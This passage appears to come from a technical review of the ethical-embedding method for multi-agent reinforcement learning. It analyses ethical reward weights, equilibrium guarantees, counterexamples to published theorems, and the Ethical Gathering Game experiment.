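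The principle doesn't cover cases where the other agents randomise. This makes no difference in a one-shot game, where the payoff against a randomising opponent is an average of the payoffs against its separate actions, so if cooperating is the better reply to each action, it is the better reply to any mixture. The averaging argument fails when a state can recur, because a randomising opponent may act one way on the first visit and another way on the second, which no deterministic policy of the kind considered here can do. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) describes a related obstacle to extending a theorem about one-shot games to Markov games. The conditions for indifference have coefficients that are fixed in a one-shot game but depend on the agents' strategies in a Markov game.

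This can make the theorem fail, as a small game with $\gamma = 0.5$ shows. At each step, agent 1 stays or leaves, and agent 2, which has no rewards of its own, plays A or B.

- Staying earns an evaluative reward of 1. The game continues if agent 2 played A and ends if it played B.
- Leaving earns nothing at once. If agent 2 played A, agent 1 moves to a final state in which it earns an evaluative reward of 4. If agent 2 played B, agent 1 gets an individual reward of 1 and the game ends.

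| How often agent 2 plays B | Ethical return from staying | Ethical return from leaving | Individual gain from leaving | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% of the time | 1.818 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 1% of the time | 1.9802 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 50.5 |

Staying is at least as ethical as leaving against every policy of agent 2. The two tie only when agent 2 never plays B, and then leaving brings no individual gain either. Staying is therefore best-ethically-dominant, so the premise of Theorem 1 holds. If agent 2 cannot randomise, an ethical weight of 1 is enough to make staying dominant. If agent 2 can play B with any probability $q > 0$, the weight must be at least $(1+q)/2q$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so no finite weight is enough. Theorem 1 is therefore false as stated, because the paper's definition of a policy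 allows randomising, but it holds if policies must be deterministic.

The tie causes the problem, and a stricter premise removes it. Suppose agent 1 loses 0.1 of individual reward by leaving whenever agent 2 plays A. Staying is then strictly better on the individual objective wherever the two choices are equally ethical, and a weight of 1.8 suffices against every opponent. This holds in general because returns change continuously with the other agents' probabilities. If the individual gain is negative at every ethical tie, it is also negative near the tie, so the ratio stays bounded. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume the stricter premise when they compute a weight. Even under this premise, a threshold calculated from deterministic opponents can be too low. Here that calculation gives 1, while the game requires 1.8.

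### Two drivers

The premise fails in some very ordinary situations. Two drivers approach each other on a road, and each can keep left or right. Neither cares which side it uses, and the only ethical reward is 1 for each driver if both have kept to the same side of the road, so that they pass safely. (Ethical rewards may depend only on the state and the agent's own action, so the drivers choose sides in one step and earn the reward in the next, when the state shows both choices.)

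When two drivers meet, the only ethical choice for each is to keep to the same side as the other, whether left or right. Neither keeping left nor keeping right is ethically dominant, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. Both keeping left is an ethical equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third, each driver picks left or right with equal probability. Neither driver can do better by changing policy alone, because either side has an even chance of matching the other driver's, but they fail to pass safely half the time.

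Raising the weight multiplies the reward for matching by the same number in every case, so it favours neither side and makes neither policy dominant. The drivers face an equilibrium selection problem because they need to reach the same equilibrium and the rewards don't determine which one.

A traffic law can make keeping right ethical whatever the other driver does, by changing the ethical reward. The designer drops the reward for matching the other driver and instead penalises keeping left by 1. If one driver gains 0.2 from keeping left, any ethical weight above 0.2 then makes keeping right dominant. The designer cannot simply add the penalty to the old reward. If the other driver kept left anyway, keeping right would avoid the penalty but keeping left would earn the reward for matching, so no policy would be best on both parts of the ethical reward.

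### Three strengths of guarantee

The guarantees differ between papers on this method. In the workshop paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for a weight at which every Nash equilibrium of the single-reward game is best-ethical. They argue that if a weight makes the best-ethically-dominant equilibrium dominant, any slightly larger weight is enough. The prisoner's dilemma shows why the weight must be larger. At a weight of exactly 2, cooperating is dominant, but defecting against a cooperator earns the same 5 as cooperating, so one-sided defection is still an equilibrium, which it no longer is at 2.01.

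The argument is sound for best-ethical equilibria, provided $\pi^i$ is dominant against randomising opponents too. Once the weight exceeds the largest ratio, a less ethical policy always earns less than $\pi^i$, so it is never a best response. The workshop theorem's stronger claim, that all the remaining equilibria are best-ethically-dominant, doesn't follow, because each policy in an equilibrium only has to be best against the policies the others actually follow.

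The 2023 paper requires only that at least one dominant equilibrium be best-ethical, and it drops the small addition to the weight. It still describes the computed weight as one that makes the ethical equilibrium "the only Nash equilibrium". This can be false at the smallest sufficient weight, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) sets the weakest requirement, defining an ethical environment as one where at least one Nash equilibrium is best-ethical. If cooperating earns an ethical reward of 1, Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 meets this definition at any positive weight, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium without ethical rewards. However, mutual defection remains an equilibrium until the weight passes 1. Without ethical rewards, a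 player does better to cooperate if it expects the other to do so more than half the time. A weight of 0.5 lowers that threshold to a quarter, but two players who expect each other to defect will still defect.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues aim for an environment "where the only optimal behaviour is the intended, aligned behaviour". They also want any third-party agent to learn that behaviour, whatever its learning algorithm. Their definition does not guarantee this, and they offer no theorem that does. They assume that a large enough weight exists and test candidate weights by training agents.

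*An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024) includes all three strengths. It restates the 2023 target, but for large games replaces it with a single approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching, and which need only be approximately best-ethical. It also defines a "strong" ethical game, in which every Nash equilibrium is best-ethical, and proposes to obtain one by choosing a weight much larger than 1. The paper does not prove that such a weight is enough, and in a game where a norm violation brings lasting benefits, a weight of 10 could easily be too small.

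| Guarantee | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag Hunt | Two drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Nash equilibrium is best-ethical | Weight of 2 or more | Any positive weight | Any positive weight |
| At least one dominant equilibrium is best-ethical | Weight of 2 or more | Weight of 1 or more | No weight |
| Every Nash equilibrium is best-ethical | Weight above 2 | Weight above 1 | Any positive weight |

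Every equilibrium of the drivers' game is ethical, but one driver may aim for the left-hand equilibrium while the other aims for the right-hand one. Dominance rules this out because each agent's best policy doesn't depend on what the other does. A designer would want a dominant equilibrium that is ethical and no unethical equilibria. Under the strict premise, an ethical weight above the largest ratio achieves both.

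The confident wording in these papers fits the single-agent result better than the multi-agent one. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that the single-agent result covers every optimal policy. A single learner's optimal policies all earn the same return, so it doesn't matter which one the learner finds. Several learners, however, can settle into equilibria that differ both in return and in how ethical they are.

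### Testing whether the premise holds

To use Theorem 1, a designer has to know that the game has a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave a test for this to future work. They call it challenging because testing whether a Markov game has a dominant equilibrium "is still an open problem", citing a 2021 overview of multi-agent learning.

A procedure due to the logician Alfred Tarski can decide whether a finite game has a dominant policy, provided that policies depend only on the current state and the game's numbers are rational. It applies because the claim that such a policy exists reduces to polynomial inequalities in finitely many real variables. However, no known test runs in reasonable time. Even if the other agents never randomise, checking one candidate policy by brute force means solving a separate decision problem for each joint policy they could follow.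 The two-agent gathering game has 18,432 states in its simplified form and seven actions, so the other agent has $7^{18{,}432}$ deterministic policies, a number with more than 15,000 digits.

Results on related questions suggest that a fast general test for dominance is unlikely. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* proves that, for Markov games whose players cannot see the state, deciding whether an equilibrium without randomising exists is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) studies the problem of checking whether a proposed joint strategy is an equilibrium in a game of limited length. For Nash equilibria, this takes exponential time in the worst case. For subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each strategy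 must be a best response from every point in the game and not just from the start, a moderate amount of memory is enough. Neither paper addresses dominance, and there still appears to be no efficient test for it.

Designers therefore have to argue for the premise for each game, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do informally for the gathering game. This becomes harder as games grow. Mayoral Macau and colleagues call the assumption that each agent has an optimal behaviour independent of the others "hardly true" in larger and more realistic environments. Their own method does not need this assumption, but it provides only the weaker guarantee.

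## Computing the smallest sufficient weight

The existence theorem guarantees that a large enough weight exists but does not give its size. The bound behind it is of little practical use because it takes a maximum over every policy the other agents could follow. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid that maximum by solving single-agent problems in two rounds, with one problem per agent in each round. The first round finds the joint policy the designer wants, and the second finds the weight that sustains it.

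### Why the weight should be small

A weight far above the threshold can make learning harder, even though it leaves the best policies unchanged. An agent estimates the merged return of each action, and any error in the ethical part of that estimate grows with the weight. Suppose two harmless routes take five and nine steps, each step lowers the return by 1, and both routes earn an ethical return of 1. The shorter route's merged return is higher by 4, but at a weight of 1,000, a 1% error in the ethical part changes the estimate by 10, which is enough to hide the difference. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the minimal weight because an excessive one could make agents disregard their individual objective.

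Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give a second reason to keep the weight small: rewards may cost the designer something once the agents are deployed. This applies more to praise than to penalties. Raising the weight from 2 to 10 makes paying rescuers five times as expensive, but a penalty that nobody incurs costs nothing at any weight.

### Finding the target

The process assumes that each agent has a single best-ethical policy that is the same whatever the others do. (This is the strict version of the theorem's premise.) Any behaviour by the others will then reveal that policy, so the designer can choose the others' behaviour arbitrarily:

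1. Pick any policy for each agent. For the gathering game, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had both agents stand still forever.
2. For each agent in turn, hold the others at those policies. The agent now faces a Markov decision process with an individual and an ethical reward.
3. Solve that problem lexicographically. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, finds an optimal policy by repeatedly updating each state's return from the returns of the states that can follow it. The lexicographic version keeps only the actions with the highest ethical return and picks the one among them with the highest individual return. It costs no more than the ordinary version.
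4. Join the resulting policies into one joint policy, the target equilibrium.

In one version of the drowning-child example, two agents decide at the same moment whether to dive in. Diving lowers an agent's individual reward by 1. One rescuer is enough, and two rescuers share the credit, so an agent that dives earns an ethical return of 1 if it dives alone and 0.5 if both dive. Walking past earns 0. (The credit arrives one step later, when the state shows both choices; discounting is left out here.) Diving is the more ethical choice whatever the other agent does, so step 3 returns "dive" for both. The target has both agents dive, although only one is needed, because the ethical reward still gives a second rescuer some credit.

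Now let each agent also phone for help, with no penalty and an ethical return of 0.6. Phoning is better than diving if the other agent dives, and worse if it walks past. If the arbitrary policies have both agents walking past, step 3 still returns "dive" for each. But both agents diving is not an ethical equilibrium, since either could raise its ethical return from 0.5 to 0.6 by phoning instead. The four steps don't detect this error. A simple precaution is to repeat them with different arbitrary policies. If the targets differ, the premise is false, although matching targets do not prove it true.

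### Finding the weight

For each agent, the designer next fixes the other agents at their target policies and finds the smallest weight the agent needs to follow its own target policy. This is the single-agent problem from 2021, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues solve with an algorithm based on the convex hull.

The garbage example shows how it works. At weight $w$, a policy with individual return $V_0$ and ethical return $V_e$ is worth $V_0 + wV_e$, which is a straight line in $w$. The three policies give these lines:

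- Throw the garbage at the other agent: $4.67 - 10w$
- Leave the bin unused: $2.27$
- Use the bin: $0.59 + 2.4w$

The highest line changes at the thresholds given earlier, $(4.67 - 2.27)/10 = 0.24$ and $(2.27 - 0.59)/2.4 = 0.7$. The algorithm can ignore policies whose lines are never the highest, because they lie outside the convex hull.

The algorithm computes the hull, which is the set of policies that are best at some positive ethical weight. It then picks out the policies that maximise both ethical parts and finds a weight at which they do at least as well as the rest in every state. With $n$ policies and $|S|$ states, this last step requires solving $n \cdot |S|$ inequalities whose only unknown is the weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then add a small amount, such as 0.01, so that the ethical policy scores strictly higher than the others. Nearly all the computation goes into the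 hull, which takes on the order of $n \log n$ times as long as ordinary value iteration.

In the game, the designer runs this algorithm once per agent and uses the largest of the resulting weights for everyone. Treating each agent separately avoids the need for a convex hull that covers several agents at once. According to Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, researchers have extended the convex hull to several agents only when all of them share exactly the same objective.

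In the one-rescuer game, each agent's partner dives, so diving is worth $-1 + 0.5w$ and walking past is worth 0. The smallest sufficient weight is therefore 2.

### When the target is not the hardest case

The second round tests each agent only against partners who already behave ethically. Let $G$ and $L$ again be the individual gain and the ethical loss from a switch. The process computes the first of these two numbers, and dominance requires the second:

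$$w_{\text{Nash}} = \max_{i,\,\rho^i,\,s} \frac{G}{L} \;\text{ with the others at the target}, \qquad w_{\text{dom}} = \max_{i,\,\rho^i,\,\rho^{-i},\,s} \frac{G}{L}$$

Both maxima run over cases with $L > 0$. The second covers more cases, so it can be larger than the first but never smaller. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rule out a larger second maximum by assumption. Their Condition 1 requires that the target be a Nash equilibrium of the single-reward game if and only if it is also a dominant equilibrium. Every dominant equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so the condition adds only that the target must be dominant whenever it is a Nash equilibrium. By Theorem 2, a weight that makes the target a Nash equilibrium therefore also makes it dominant. The proof takes one line because the result follows directly from Condition 1, which the designer has to check for each game.

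The one-rescuer game satisfies it, but a variant in which the child needs two rescuers does not. Suppose diving together earns each agent an ethical return of 1, and diving alone earns 0.25 for the attempt. Diving still lowers an agent's individual return by 1.

| | One rescuer is enough | Two rescuers are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical return from diving if the other dives | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ethical return from diving if the other walks past | 1 | 0.25 |
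| Weight needed if the other dives | 2 | 1 |
| Weight needed if the other walks past | 1 | 4 |
| Weight the process computes | 2 | 1 |
| Weight needed for dominance | 2 | 4 |

The process covers the case where the agent's partner is already diving. If one rescuer is enough, this is when the agent is hardest to motivate, because a second rescuer adds little. But if two are needed, the agent is hardest to motivate when its partner walks past, which the process doesn't cover.

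Even at a weight of 2, twice what the process computes, there are two equilibria. If both agents dive, each earns $-1 + 2 = 1$, and neither gains by not diving. If neither dives, an agent that dives alone earns $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$ instead of 0, so neither moves and the child drowns. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other. At a weight of 2, diving is a best response if the other agent dives at least a third of the time. At 1.01, just above the computed weight, the other agent must dive at least about 98.7% of the time. From a weight of 4 upwards, diving is a best response whatever the other agent does.

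If cooperating in one of the two-player dilemmas from the background section earns an ethical reward of 1 and defecting earns 0, the weight needed is $T - R$ (greed) against a cooperator and $P - S$ (fear) against a defector. Condition 1 holds if greed is at least as strong as fear. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 passes this test, since greed is 2 and fear is 1. Stag Hunt fails, since greed is −1 and fear is 1. The process accepts any positive weight in Stag Hunt, although dominance needs a weight of 1. Passing the one-round test is not enough for a longer game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, an odd opponent raised the weight needed for dominance to 29, while the process would still compute 2.

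Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say informally that the condition applies when it is enough for some of the agents to intervene, as in the pond rescue and the Cleanup game, where only a few of the apple gatherers have to stop now and then to mend the water supply. This does not imply, as they conclude, that an agent needs the greatest weight when the others already behave ethically. Suppose three agents pass the pond and the child needs two rescuers. Diving earns 0.25 alone, 1 if two dive and 2/3 if all three do. Two of the three agents are enough, yet an agent needs a weight of 1.5 to dive when both others dive and 4 when neither does. The process would compute 1.5, and at that weight nobody diving is also an equilibrium.

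When Condition 1 may not hold, the designer can repeat the second round against other partners, especially ones who do nothing, and keep the largest weight found. This gives the exact answer in the small rescue games, because the partners have only two actions and any random mixture of the two is an average of cases already covered. In a game with many states, it gives only a lower bound on the weight needed for dominance, though usually a tighter one than a single run gives.

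### Rescaling the ethical rewards

A designer must assign numbers to ethical rewards, but ethics doesn't determine their units. Theorem 3 partly resolves this problem. If the designer multiplies an agent's normative rewards by one positive number and its evaluative rewards by another, then reruns the process, the target equilibrium stays the same. It is dominant in both resulting environments, provided Condition 1 holds in both. The factors can differ between agents. The proof uses the earlier result that rescaling doesn't change the set of ethical policies, along with Theorem 2, which gives a suitable weight for each version.

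If the designer of the one-rescuer game multiplies the ethical rewards by 10, the ethical return from diving with a partner rises from 0.5 to 5, and the computed weight falls from 2 to 0.2. The weight times the return is still 1, so the incentive doesn't change. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the theorem to defend the reward of 0.7 for donating an apple in their gathering game, pointing out that a reward of 2.34 would have led to the same ethical equilibria.

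The weight does change, and not always in proportion. In the garbage example, dividing only the penalty by 100 turns the first line into $4.67 - 0.1w$. Using the bin is still the ethical policy, but it now overtakes throwing the garbage when $w$ passes $4.08/2.5 \approx 1.63$. With the old weight of 0.71, the agent would throw garbage at its neighbour.

Under Theorem 3, the designer can also add a constant to each part of the reward. This is safe if every policy collects the constant for the same number of steps. But if reaching a goal ends the game, a bonus of 0.1 per step rewards an agent for delaying that goal.

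The theorem does not cover changes to which acts earn rewards, or to single rewards within a part. In the one-rescuer game, when phoning earned a reward of 0.6, no single policy was ethical against everything the other agent might do. A reward of 0.4 would make diving the more ethical choice in every case again. The designer's judgement of how phoning compares with diving therefore still matters just as much.

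### Which states the weight has to cover

The maximum in the weight formula is taken over states as well as policies, and the choice of states can greatly change the result. In a 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz applied the single-agent algorithm to a simulated delivery robot that has to carry a package across a bridge without pushing anyone into the river, and should rescue people who fall in. The weight was 0.53 when she required ethical behaviour to be optimal only from the starting state, and 3.56 when she required it from every state.

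The state that needs the larger weight is one in which the robot is about to deliver the package but has to turn back for a rescue. A simplified version shows why this is expensive. Let delivery and rescue earn 1 each, let delivery end the episode, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot is one step from its goal, and someone is drowning $d$ steps behind it. Delivering at once earns an individual return of 1. Rescuing first earns an ethical return of $0.9^{d-1}$ and, after the walk back, an individual return of $0.9^{2d}$. The weight needed is therefore

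$$\frac{1 - 0.9^{2d}}{0.9^{\,d-1}}$$

The smallest sufficient weight is 0.19 when the person is one step away, about 1 at five steps and about 2.3 at ten. It rises with distance because discounting reduces the value of the rescue while the delivery keeps its full value. The conflict is much milder from the start of the route, because the delivery is then discounted too.

The weight should be large enough in every state, not only the starting state. An agent that behaves ethically from the start may never reach the states where a smaller weight fails, but a learning agent explores and makes mistakes, and in a shared environment other agents can push it into situations it would not have chosen. An agent trained with a weight of 0.53 that finds itself next to the goal would have good reason to deliver the package and let the person drown. For this reason, the definition of dominance in the multi-agent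 method requires the inequality to hold in every state. The 2021 algorithm requires the same, although the published check for the garbage example uses only returns from the starting state.

Dargasz trained an agent from random starting positions at a weight of 3.45, slightly below the value needed for all states. In 1,000 test episodes it delivered every package, pushed nobody and rescued someone in all 874 episodes in which a person ended up in the water. The rarest states may never have come up in these tests, so the results do not show that the agent behaves ethically in them.

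Covering every state also requires knowing what the states are. The bridge environment had too many to list by hand, so Dargasz estimated them by placing the robot and the people at random and then taking random actions. If such sampling misses the state that needs the most weight, the algorithm returns a weight that is too small, with no sign of the error.

Dargasz also argues that the method cannot be applied directly to environments with chance events, because it assumes that each action leads to a single next state. This seems to be a limitation of the 2021 implementation rather than the method, since Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed weights for the gathering game, where apples regrow at random. If the transition probabilities are known, the algorithm can average over the possible next states, as ordinary value iteration does. Estimating those probabilities from samples would weaken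 the guarantee.

### Several ranked values

People usually care about several values, some more than others. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the single-agent method to a ranked list of values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. Each value has its own reward, positive for praiseworthy acts and negative for blameworthy ones. The agent's goal becomes one more value, achievement, which may not rank first. The ethical policy is the best one in the lexicographic order.

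They prove that in any finite environment some positive weights make this policy optimal, starting with the lowest values and working up. With two values, the largest ratio of gain to loss sets the weight, as before. With three, they first merge the two lowest values into a single reward with suitable weights, then apply the two-value method to that reward and the top value. Repeating this step extends the proof to any number of values.

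To find the weights, they compute the convex hull, take the lexicographically best policy $\pi_*$ from it, and solve a linear program (a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints, for which fast algorithms exist). From a starting state $s_0$ it is

$$\min_{w}\; w \cdot V^{\pi_*}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot V^{\pi_*}(s_0) \ge w \cdot V^{\pi}(s_0) + \epsilon \;\text{ for every other } \pi \text{ on the hull}$$

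where all the weights are positive, achievement has weight 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. With several starting states, each contributes its own constraints. States that an agent can reach only later do not, so the problem of the delivery robot returns here.

The example is a car that should, in order of priority, avoid hitting pedestrians (safety), avoid bumpy ground (comfort) and get to its destination quickly (achievement). The policy that cares only about the destination returns 10 on achievement, but −20 and −7.5 on the other two values. The ethical policy returns 6 on achievement and 0 on the other two. The computed weights are 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. An agent trained with Q-learning in the resulting environment learned the ethical policy.

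Safety ranks above comfort but has the smaller weight, because a weight reflects how much an agent could gain by sacrificing a value in this environment and depends little on the value's importance. These weights may also not be the smallest that satisfy the constraints. The program minimises the merged return of the ethical policy, which is 6 whatever the weights on comfort and safety, because that policy incurs no penalties. All weights that satisfy the constraints are therefore equally good under this objective. A designer who wants small weights to help learning would have to minimise the weights themselves.

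Ranking values also avoids a problem with the earlier definition, under which some games have no ethical policy. In the pharmacy example, breaking in loses 1 on the normative part but allows praise worth 1.8, so no policy is best on both. If the designer ranks the norm above the praise, waiting is the ethical policy. Ignoring the agent's own goal, the agent prefers waiting when the weight on the norm is more than 1.8 times the weight on the praise. The designer has to decide which value comes first, but a best policy now always exists.

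Computing time rises steeply with the number of values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed the algorithm on a synthetic grid with one dimension per value and seven cells per dimension. Computing the hull took about 6 seconds with four values, 12 minutes with six, and 4.8 hours with seven, where the grid has 823,543 states. The other two steps together took hundredths of a second at most. If people change their minds about the ranking, the designer can keep the hull and repeat only those two steps.

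All of this concerns one agent, as does the journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026). A version for games would need each agent to have a policy that is lexicographically best whatever the others do, a stronger requirement than before because it must hold at every rank. It would also need a new way of combining the agents' results, since taking the largest weight for each value no longer works. Suppose one agent can gain 10 in achievement by giving up 1 in comfort, so it needs a comfort weight of at least 10. Another agent can gain 1 in achievement by giving up 1 in comfort, or 1 in comfort by giving up 1 in safety, so weights of 1 on both values are enough for it. If the first agent faces no choices about safety, the largest weights are 10 for comfort and 1 for safety.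 At those weights, the second agent gains 9 by giving up safety for comfort.

The remedy is to put every agent's constraints into one linear program, which here gives both values a weight of at least 10. A solution exists by the same bottom-up argument, as long as the number of constraints is finite. The designer would still need a counterpart of Condition 1, because constraints computed against ethical partners may again miss the hardest case. With several weights, raising one to handle a difficult partner can require raising all those above it.

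## The Ethical Gathering Game and its two-agent experiment

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested their process on a small game they designed, the Ethical Gathering Game. Two agents of unequal ability collect apples and can pass them on through a donation box. The game is based on several well-known test games about apples, and selfish behaviour causes a different kind of harm in each.

### The games it comes from

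In the original Gathering game by Leibo and colleagues, each apple reappears a fixed number of frames after a player takes it, however many other apples are left, so players cannot exhaust the supply. A greedy player harms only its rival. Players can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival, and agents learned to fire more often when the removal lasted longer.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie et al., 2017) describes a commons game in which agents can exhaust the supply of apples by overharvesting. An apple's chance of regrowing at each step depends on how many other apples lie within two cells of it: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. If the agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

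Perolat and colleagues' agents passed through three phases. At first they moved at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes, they harvested so well that they emptied the map halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had by moving at random. Later they learned to hit each other with a beam that removes an agent for 25 steps. This left fewer agents harvesting at any one time, so the apples recovered. An agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably, because no other agent could take the apples it left.

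*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses the commons game, under the name Harvest, alongside a second game, Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a distant aquifer. Waste builds up in the aquifer and slows regrowth, and each episode starts with just enough waste to stop it completely, so no apples grow until an agent leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns nothing, while agents who stay in the field can collect the apples. Cleanup therefore requires agents to contribute to the group rather than hold back for its good, as they must in Harvest.

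Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the original Gathering game as having a depletion problem, in which apples keep appearing only while at least one remains and the game ends when none are left. Leibo and colleagues' rules include neither condition. The description is closer to the commons game, although that game, too, ends at a fixed last step. The mistake may come from the software, since Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues built their game on a public program called CommonsGame. It doesn't affect their results, because their own version has no depletion.

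They took the idea of unequal agents from *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2018). That paper is concerned with how apples are distributed between agents, although they describe it, too, as concerned with depletion. In its version of Gathering, the stronger agent moves two cells while the weaker one moves one, and apples return after five time frames by default. The stronger agent takes most of the apples and leaves the weaker one "starving". Sun and colleagues reduce the reward an agent perceives for an apple if it has collected others in the last few steps, so it has less reason to chase the next one. This helped the weaker agent when apples were abundant but made little difference when they were scarce.

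### The rules

The Ethical Gathering Game takes place on a 4 by 3 grid in which three cells grow apples. At each step, an apple cell that holds neither an apple nor an agent has a 5% chance of growing an apple, regardless of the state of the other cells. An agent gathers an apple by stepping onto its cell. If both agents step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. Efficiency gives no other advantage.

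An agent can move in four directions, stand still, donate an apple to the box or take one out. It can use the box from anywhere on the grid, and it has no beam. The box holds at most 1, 5 or 15 apples, depending on the version. An agent survives if it holds at least 10 apples. Agents never eat their apples, so an agent's count falls only when it donates.

| Reward | Amount | When the agent receives it |
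|---|---|---|
| Individual | −1 | At every step while it holds fewer than 10 apples |
| Individual | +1 | When it gathers an apple |
| Individual | −1 | When it gives an apple away |
| Normative | −1 | When it takes from the box while holding 10 or more |
| Evaluative | +0.7 | When it donates while holding more than 10 and the box has room |

The payoffs that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report imply that taking an apple from the box does not earn the +1. A poor agent still has a selfish reason to take one, because its penalty of 1 per step stops once it holds 10 apples. Its survival depends on this self-interest, since neither ethical reward depends on whether a poor agent accepts help.

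The agents see a simplified state. Each knows both positions, which cells have apples, and roughly how full the box is. It knows its own apple count only as none, too few, exactly enough or more than enough, and it doesn't know its rival's count. This reduces the number of states from more than 5 million to 18,432, but it also means the agents no longer play a Markov game as the theorems define it. For example, an agent with nine apples and an agent with one are in the same simplified state, although the next apple saves only the agent with nine.

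The discount factor is 0.8, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider farsighted enough for a task that can take hundreds of steps. But at that rate a reward 20 steps away counts for about 1% of its value, so the agents act mostly on rewards expected in the next few steps.

### The payoffs in one state

To show how the ethical weight $w$ changes an agent's incentives, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues work out the immediate rewards in one state. Both agents have more than 10 apples, the box is neither full nor empty, and no apple is within reach. An agent's payoff then depends only on its own action:

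| Action | Merged reward | At $w = 1$ | At $w = 1.9$ | At $w = 2.2$ | At $w = 2.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate | $0.7w - 1$ | −0.3 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Take from the box | $-w$ | −1 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Donating yields more reward than doing nothing when the weight $w$ exceeds about 1.43 ($0.7w > 1$). Taking from the box yields less reward than doing nothing at any positive weight, and less than donating once the weight exceeds about 0.59.

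The process produced weights that are all higher than this: 2.2 when the box holds one apple, 2.6 when it holds five and 1.9 when it holds fifteen. For the five-apple version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report a separate weight for each agent, 2.6 for the weaker and 1.6 for the stronger, and the process uses the larger one for both. The researchers expected the weaker agent to need a higher weight because it gathers less efficiently.

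### What the agents did

Two Q-learners trained together for 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps in each version of the game, each treating the other as part of the environment. For comparison, another pair trained on the individual rewards alone. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then ran the learned policies 50 times for 400 steps. Computing a weight took an hour on a 12-core machine, and training took a day per ethical environment.

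| | No ethical reward | Box of 1 | Box of 5 | Box of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent's apples | 8.5 ± 2.1 | 15.5 ± 3.6 | 15.1 ± 2.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 |
| Stronger agent's apples | 34.5 ± 6.9 | 27.5 ± 5.4 | 21.4 ± 4.3 | 14.6 ± 3.5 |
| Apples left in the box | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 14.9 |
| Total | 43.0 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 |
| Runs in which both survive | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gini ratio | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

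Without ethical rewards, the stronger agent ended up with 80% of the apples, although efficiency only decides ties. With ethical rewards, the agents learned to use the box as intended. In single runs that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues plot, the stronger agent first collected enough for itself, then began donating between steps 96 and 140. The weaker agent took apples from the box until about step 180 or 200. In the run with the largest box, the weaker agent also donated, at steps 220 and 267, once its own survival was secure.

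Each version seems to have been trained only once. If so, the spreads in the table show variation from random regrowth, not variation between training runs.

The survival rate also depends heavily on stopping at step 400, a limit that is not in the game's rules. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this length because about 20 apples would grow even in the worst case, with both agents blocking an apple cell throughout, and that is enough for both. But without ethical rewards the weaker agent gathers about 8.5 apples in 400 steps, and at that rate it would reach the 10 it needs by about step 470. The ethical rewards made the weaker agent safe sooner, but in a run as long as a training episode, both agents would usually survive without any donations.

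### Where the apples went

The total ranges only from 41.5 to 44 across the four versions, so the ethical rewards barely changed how much the agents gathered. They changed who held the apples, and in the larger versions they left many apples with neither agent.

With the one-apple box, the stronger agent ends up with 7 fewer apples than without ethical rewards, and the weaker agent with 7 more. This is enough for both to survive in every run, so larger boxes can't improve survival. As the box grows, the weaker agent's count falls from 15.5 apples to 15.1 and then 12.4. The stronger agent's count falls much further, so the gap between them shrinks.

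With two agents, the corrected Gini ratio that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use is the difference between the agents' apple counts divided by their sum, excluding apples in the box. From the smallest box to the largest, the ratio falls from 0.28 to 0.08, but both agents end up with fewer apples. Philosophers call this levelling down, meaning that equality rises because the better-off lose and nobody gains.

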